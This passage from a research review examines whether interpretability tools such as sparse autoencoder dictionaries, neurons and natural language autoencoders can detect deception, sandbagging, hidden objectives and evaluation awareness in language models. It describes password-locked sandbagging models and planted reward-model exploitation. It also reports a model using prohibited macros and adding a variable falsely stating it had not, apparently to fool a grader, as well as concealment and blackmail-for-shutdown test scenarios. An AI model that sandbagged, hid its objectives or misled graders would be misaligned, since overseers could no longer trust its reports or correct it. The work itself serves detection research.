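The researchers then used a Goodfire dictionary to try to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in the version with snails and slugs. They hand-picked more than 100 entries with labels related to deception, scheming, identity and concealment, and set them to values between −1 (full suppression) and +1 (the maximum). The model kept claiming to be a snail, and it still lied when the entry for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. Suppressing an entry for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

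There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three entries at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the model much less coherent. Maximising an entry for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. An entry for people falling for trickery could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers. Changing identity entries often reduced the output to fragments such as "I am is".

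These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that the labelled deception entries in Llama also seldom fired during the lies. If so, suppressing them would have removed little. If the dictionary splits deception among many entries, suppressing one would leave the rest in place. Avoiding a topic is also easier than changing a strategy, because the model can leave out the word "banana" and still do everything else the prompt asks, whereas answering honestly in the game means giving up the goal that the prompt sets.

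### What the insider-trading prompts separate

A second experiment in *The Secret Agenda* seems more encouraging. The researchers wrote 149 prompts that tempt a simulated stock trader to use inside information, and sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses into three groups: "engagement" (making the trade), "helpful" (finding the trade without making it), and "refusal" (everything else). They compared dictionary activations for engagement and refusal without using labels to choose entries. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters in dictionaries for both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

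The two groups of responses differ in whether the model trades, not in whether it lies, although DeLeeuw and colleagues describe them as deceptive and compliant. A model could make the trade and openly admit why, or refuse and give a false reason. In the smaller model, the entries that best separated the groups were labeled as quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions, and trade execution code. A response that places an order would naturally activate several of these. The clusters therefore show that a dictionary can distinguish trading from refusing, but they provide little evidence about how well it covers deception.

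### Three explanations and a way to separate them

There are three plausible reasons why the labelled entries did not fire during the lies. The dictionary may have no entry for the model's own deception. It may have one with a label that nobody would search for. Or the labelled entries may fire on talk about deception rather than on the act itself. The third explanation is compatible with either of the others, because it concerns only the entries that already have a deception label.

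Small changes to the game would help separate them. If researchers made the model a Liberal in half of the games and asked the same question, it would say "I am a Liberal" truthfully in some games and falsely in others. An entry that responded differently to the sentence in these two cases would have to track the model's role or the truth of its claim.

The test also needs true statements by Fascists and lies by Liberals, to distinguish an entry that detects lies from one that detects a player's role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this problem in the game Werewolf, where a lie detector could succeed just by recognising which players are werewolves. Suppose deceptive players lie in 90% of their statements, honest players lie in 2%, and both groups make equally many statements. An entry that fires on every statement by a deceptive player, true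 or false, would have an AUROC of 0.94 as a lie detector. If each role produced equal numbers of lies and true statements, its AUROC would be 0.5.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words, and it includes data suitable for this test. Its 6,464 statements come from Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out by their crewmates. The statements cover all four combinations of role and truthfulness. Crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 of their lies come from replaying a situation with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. Lies told on instruction may differ internally from lies told to win, so an entry that detects only one kind would need further tests.

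With such data, researchers could score every entry in the dictionary, whatever its label. They would choose the best entry on half of the games, then test it on the other half and on an unrelated scenario. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Labelled entries on honest talk about lying | Best entry of any label on new lies |
|---|---|---|
| No entry exists | Could fire or not | Fails, although a probe succeeds |
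| The entry has the wrong label | Could fire or not | Succeeds, with a label for something else |
| Labelled entries track the topic | Fire | Could succeed or fail |

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a quick way to test for the third explanation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took entries that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted a few words associated with each entry into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made 45–90% of the entries fire. The equivalent test for deception would insert words such as "secret" and "trick" into an honest report. An entry that fired on the result would probably be responding to vocabulary.

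The first row of the table requires a probe that works on new kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes transferred even worse in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, than in Gemma. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, linear probes trained on ordinary lies had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14 at the two layers they examined, while probes trained on the denials themselves reached about 0.95. The denials were detectable, but in nearly the opposite direction from ordinary lies, so a single entry would probably not cover both kinds well.

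### Labelled entries that did respond

Other experiments have found deception entries that respond to a model's behaviour. In one, researchers took ready-made questions and answers, added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and selected the entries in Goodfire's dictionaries whose activations differed most between the two versions. They tested ten of these entries on the game Among Us. An entry for promoting honesty distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for "acts of deception and dishonesty" reached 0.851. Four of the ten scored exactly 0.5, which is chance level. An entry for contexts involving deception or lying scored 0.182, so it fired more for crewmates. It looks like an entry for the topic of deception, since crewmates have good reason to discuss who is lying. The two high scores may reflect the impostor role instead of lying, because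 the test compared roles.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) combined 1,598 entries whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". It summarised each entry's activations over a response by their maximum, minimum and mean, and trained a linear classifier on these values. On held-out responses, the classifier caught most lies while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest responses. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of honest responses.

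This is the best evidence that labelled entries carry information about lying, but it applies to the entries as a group rather than to any single entry. In terms of coverage, deception would count as spread over many entries, without a clean entry of its own. A classifier built on 1,598 randomly chosen entries would show whether choosing entries by label helped at all. The training examples came from the dataset that Moustafa and colleagues used for their probes, and those probes transferred poorly to other lies even with access to a whole dictionary. If lies are rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% could make most alarms false.

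The dictionary that failed in the Secret Agenda game also has a positive steering result. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) adjusted entries for deception and roleplay in Llama 3.3 70B, including one with the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The researchers prompted the model to attend to its own processing and asked about conscious experience. The model claimed to be conscious nearly every time when they suppressed the entries, and mostly denied it when they amplified them. Nobody knows which answer is true, so this part of the study can't show that the entries control honesty.

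The same adjustments also changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper suggests the entries may belong to a general honesty axis. However, a model that repeats a misconception may simply be wrong, and steering can change accuracy without involving any intention to deceive. The two steering studies need not conflict, since moderate steering may be enough to switch a model between two plausible answers but not enough to override an instruction to win.

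### Sandbagging and concealment

A model can lie about its abilities by performing poorly, without producing a false sentence that could activate a dictionary entry. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Two of the underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that showed their full ability only when given a password. After the contest, the researchers checked whether Goodfire's dictionary for the original Llama model would have helped.

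Some of the strongest entries on Cedar and Oak concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such entries were less common in the original model, whose top entries more often concerned mathematical and logical reasoning. One entry, for the assistant acknowledging that its information may be incorrect, fired more on Cedar during capability tests than during ordinary chat, and this increase was larger than in the original model or in Cedar after it received the password. But the increase was relative to Cedar's unusually low activations in ordinary chat. The entry's strength also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging.

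The original model would have raised a false alarm, because its top entry on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. The researchers disagreed about whether the dictionary would have helped the auditors, who would not have had the original model or the password for comparison.

Linear probes for deception did better on Cedar. They scored it higher than the original Llama 3.3 70B, and the scores fell when the researchers supplied the password. But the probes missed Oak, and they gave false positives on harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the other team had trained into some models. Cedar is therefore a plausible case of a signal in the activations that has no clean entry in the dictionary. The dictionary may have lacked one because it came from the model before Cedar was trained to underperform. Alternatively, Cedar may have learned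 only to imitate a weaker model and had no concept of deliberately failing.

Some evidence comes from misconduct that nobody requested. In 2026, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released to a limited group of customers, had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's interpretability tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. These cases are closer to what a monitor would face than a board game is. But like the list from Claude 3 Sonnet, they only show features that were found. Measuring coverage would also require the episodes in which no such feature fired.

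### A signal that no entry could represent

A lie may also leave a trace that isn't a direction at all. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, stacks the activations for a prompt and response into a matrix with one row per token, and measures how much of it lies outside its eight strongest components:

$$\text{residual rank} = 1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. A higher value means that the activations vary in more ways. Since this is a property of many tokens together, no single entry firing on one token could represent it.

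In three small chat models, residual rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for lies told in a roleplay as for honest answers to the same questions. It was also higher for every lie in a bluffing game where the model invented its own falsehood, though the game included only 24 lies from one model and 11 from another. Telling the models to hide their deception did not make the lies harder to detect.

Nyoma also trained linear probes for deception that worked across several models. But adding the deception direction to an honest answer produced incoherent text, and subtracting it from a lie never produced the truth in eight attempts. If this holds for larger models, the failure to steer Llama away from lying doesn't show that it lacks a representation of the lie.

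The main doubt about residual rank is that it may measure the prompt rather than deception. An instruction to play a lying character adds varied text, which could make the activations more varied whether or not the model lies. Nyoma controlled for length by padding the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:", and the lies remained perfectly separable. But repeated words probably add much less variety than an instruction does. A stricter control would use an equally long roleplay instruction in which the character tells the truth.

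## Audits of models for evaluation awareness and hidden objectives

An audit examines a model for unwanted behaviour, or looks for the cause of behaviour already noticed. Dictionary entries have helped in some audits. Each success shows that a dictionary had a usable entry for one concept, but published successes are a biased sample of auditors' attempts. An auditor whose dictionary lacks the right entry sees nothing odd, solves the case another way or not at all, and rarely has a miss to publish. As a hypothetical example, if a dictionary had usable entries for 30% of the concepts auditors need, and auditors published every success but only one miss in ten, the published record would contain 30 successes for every 7 misses, an apparent coverage of 81%.

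Researchers can remove this bias by training a model to have a hidden behaviour that they choose. They then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditor finds it. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can also count the misses.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

One success concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect car maintenance advice, they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

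Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in a dictionary of 2.1 million entries, which they had trained on part of GPT-4o's pre-training text. Their method, called model diffing, has four steps:

1. Run the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that may elicit bad behaviour, and compute how much each entry's average activation rises.
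2. Keep the 1,000 entries that rise most.
3. Add each entry's direction to the original model's activations to see whether misaligned answers appear, and keep the ten that work best. Subtract these from the retrained model's activations to see whether the misaligned answers stop.
4. Read the text that makes these ten entries fire.

The most effective entry was for a "toxic persona", and it was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions. In some cases the entry was active before the model's sampled answers showed any misalignment.

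Someone listing concepts from the retraining data would have written down "insecure code" or "wrong medical advice", but probably not a type of character. This supports the argument that dictionaries are most useful for discovery. The dictionary had an entry for this type of character even though it was trained on pre-training text, whereas the web-text dictionary of Kissane and colleagues represented refusal badly. The difference may arise because the web contains many malicious characters and few chatbots declining requests.

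The method can only rank entries in the dictionary, so it can't reveal whether the retraining also changed something the dictionary lacks. It also ignores entries whose activation falls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes both the 200 entries that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each domain. It then selects from these by hand based on their labels, favouring themes such as manipulation and mockery among the rising entries and refusal and empathy among the falling ones. An entry with a misleading label would be excluded, however much it contributed.

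### A planted objective without an entry

The clearest published miss involves a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the model that scores answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Haiku's training text included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from favoring chocolate in recipes to disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win the auditing game, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit documented errors, not just list the habits.

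In an earlier experiment, Bricken and colleagues gave this model to AI agents equipped with an SAE. The agents succeeded when the SAE was trained on the same text as the model, and failed when the made-up documents were left out of the SAE's training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new SAE on general text only and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any configuration. Its entries revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate in recipes, but no entry represented reward-model bias, the idea that connected them.

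The model does seem to represent that idea at that layer. Earlier work had found a feature for it there, and another tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on the same layer detected it. The gap is therefore in the dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues' result suggests that it comes from the training text. A survey of named concepts could easily fail to show how serious the gap is. A dictionary with a clean entry for each of the 47 habits but none for the objective would cover 98% of the 48 items.

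Adding the missing documents to the SAE's training text is of limited use, because an auditor who has those documents can search them directly. Agents that could search only the pre-training text often looked for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. Agents that also had the data from later training mostly searched that instead and did worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the missing documents may be little more than a complicated way to search them.

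### Success rates on 56 altered models

Testing a model with a single planted objective produces only one hit or miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

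| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. It ran a Goodfire dictionary on 50 generic prompts, used a language model to remove tokens whose entries had no common theme, and showed the agent the 50 strongest entries at each remaining token.

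This doesn't show that the dictionary lacked the right entries. Let $b$ be the agent's success rate without the SAE, $c$ the share of behaviours with a usable entry, and $u$ the chance that the agent sees that entry and understands its significance. If these are independent, the success rate with the SAE is

$$b + (1-b)\,c\,u .$$

With $b = 0.355$, a dictionary with entries for 80% of the behaviours would add only 2.6 percentage points if the agent used one in twenty of those entries, the same gain as from a dictionary that covered 4% of the behaviours and whose entries the agent always used. Each tool had 896 runs, so even if the runs were all independent, the standard error of the difference between two tools would be about 2.3 points. The experiment can therefore hardly distinguish either case from no benefit.

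The value of $u$ was probably low. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often under-used tools or failed to separate signal from noise or form a hypothesis from good evidence. Some of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts, so an entry for loyalty to a country might not fire on any generic prompt. If it fired among unrelated entries, the filter might remove it. To measure coverage itself, researchers could use prompts that bring out each behaviour and check whether any entry distinguishes the altered models from the original Llama.

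How much the tools helped also depended on how a behaviour was planted. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. Documents teach a model explicit statements about itself, which may be easier to find in its activations than a habit learned from examples. The hidden-objective model also learned from documents, so real misbehaviour that a model learns from rewards could be harder to detect than either benchmark suggests.

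### Describing activations in sentences

The tool that found the missing concept in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short passages of English instead of a list of active entries. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

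$$\|\mathbf{x}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbaliser, $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor and $z$ the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalisers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance, and the finished versions explained 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction only slightly, so the modules don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

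An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so a rare concept doesn't need its own entry. In the auditing game, agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to the model's training data, even though the NLA's training text didn't contain the fictional paper. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it probably inherited knowledge of the paper. The agents didn't find significantly more of the individual habits, for which the SAE was already informative.

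NLAs can miss concepts as well. One trained on activations two thirds of the way through the same model's layers mentioned specific biases but not reward models, just as earlier work had found no reward-model feature at later layers. NLAs are also too slow to run on every token of a long transcript, because they produce about 500 tokens for each activation.

NLAs also make things up, which is a more troubling fault. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for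 checking individual claims. All of these tests concern claims about the text, which a reader can verify by reading it, whereas nobody can check claims about what the model is thinking in the same way.

A case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a dictionary can help. Researchers had rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The dictionary confirmed this, because its entries for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Number endings are common in ordinary text, so it isn't surprising that the dictionary had entries for them.

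### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is part of situational awareness, which is what a model represents about itself and its circumstances. It undermines audits because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but that the model had recognised they were tests.

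To find out how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so in writing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a description of its activation at each of 50 random tokens per response. A second model marked the response as aware if any description referred to a test. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning in the published example never mentions a test, but a description of its activations reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

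No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect its beliefs. They first compared evaluations with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of the model's responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which its responses never expressed suspicion.

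They then steered the model with a direction for being tested. They computed this direction without a dictionary, by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they sampled from, steering towards the direction raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. Awareness stayed the same or fell on each, though several of the differences were within noise.

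These results are good evidence that the measure follows something like suspicion, but the percentages have no absolute meaning. If a share $q$ of a response's tokens yield a description that mentions testing, the chance of flagging the response is

$$1-(1-q)^{50},$$

which is about 5% for $q = 0.1\%$ and 40% for $q = 1\%$. The method can also miss awareness that is plainly there. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less than the model had openly stated. The statement takes up a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, and even tokens next to it gave descriptions that didn't mention a test.

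The rewritten prompts would make a good test for dictionary entries. One of them turns an exam question about identifying a chemical compound into a request from someone who has just made the compound in a laboratory. This keeps the chemistry the same and removes only the appearance of a test. An entry for "I am being tested" should fire on the exam question but not on the rewritten version. An entry that fires on both probably represents chemistry or multiple-choice questions.

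NLAs also revealed unspoken thoughts about grading in Claude Mythos Preview. During a training task that prohibited macros, a programming shortcut, the model used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The concept "someone is grading this, and I can fool them" combines situational awareness with deception. An SAE might represent it with several broader entries, none of which would be concerning on its own.

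### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

SAEs and NLAs are extra models that researchers have to train, but the original model already contains units that anyone can inspect, the neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition explained why. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading.

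Much of the case concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first described such neurons. Cammarata helped publish the original example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. On re-examination, no later neuron recovered it. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were originally interpretable, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged.

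Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures come from one function gradually extending to related inputs. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single function.

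*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a larger Qwen model, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since a description such as "Colorado" is enough to separate passages about Colorado from random text, but a monitor would also need to know whether the neuron fires on Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

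In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's activations as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One example is a neuron that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, based on what makes it fire, doesn't mention John.

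This neuron has a clear function, but it would be a poor detector for either password cracking or the Gospels. A unit can therefore be easy to understand without matching a single concept cleanly enough for monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors directly. Neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Single dictionary entries also detected harmful requests less well than trained classifiers, so these results don't establish whether neurons or entries are better detectors.

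Studies that start from neurons don't measure coverage, and neither do samples of dictionary entries, because every neuron in a model could be perfectly interpretable even if none was specific to sabotage. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so such a fact counts as a spread concept in terms of coverage, although the neurons involved generally have related meanings.

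Even if every neuron represented a single concept, the activations that most SAEs are trained on would still have superposition. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the activation, and a large model has far more neurons than an activation has dimensions, so these directions must overlap.

If Cammarata is right, the coverage question becomes simpler in some ways, because neurons don't have the gaps caused by an SAE's random seed, width, sparsity setting or training text. Arora and colleagues have already built a method for tracing a model's computations through its neurons. But concepts may still split across more neurons in larger models. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. A larger language model might likewise replace a general neuron for deception with several narrow ones. Nobody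 has yet scored neurons and dictionary entries on the same list of safety concepts, with the same thresholds for precision and recall.

### A challenge to directions as concepts

Interpreting neurons or dictionary entries assumes that a direction has a stable meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied. He also found two directions that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Under the linear representation hypothesis, applying a direction more strongly should produce more of the same concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

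One objection is that Hewitt searched for these directions by optimisation, and the model may never use them on ordinary text. He replies that he sees no reason to regard directions from SAEs as more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural". For monitoring, a direction could count as natural if the model's activations vary along it when the concept is present, which researchers can measure without steering. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, so his result refutes a general rule without discrediting any particular entry. It does weaken the evidence from steering, because Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of their intervention for each persona entry, and a direction that produces malice at one strength might do something else at another. The toxic persona entry's activation rises before anyone steers the model, and this is better evidence of what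 the entry represents.

### Less emphasis on complete decomposition

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly.

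Under these priorities, a team needs to know whether some tool, learned dictionary or not, detects the particular concept behind an incident, and how often that tool misses the concept. The team has less reason to measure what share of all concepts a dictionary covers.
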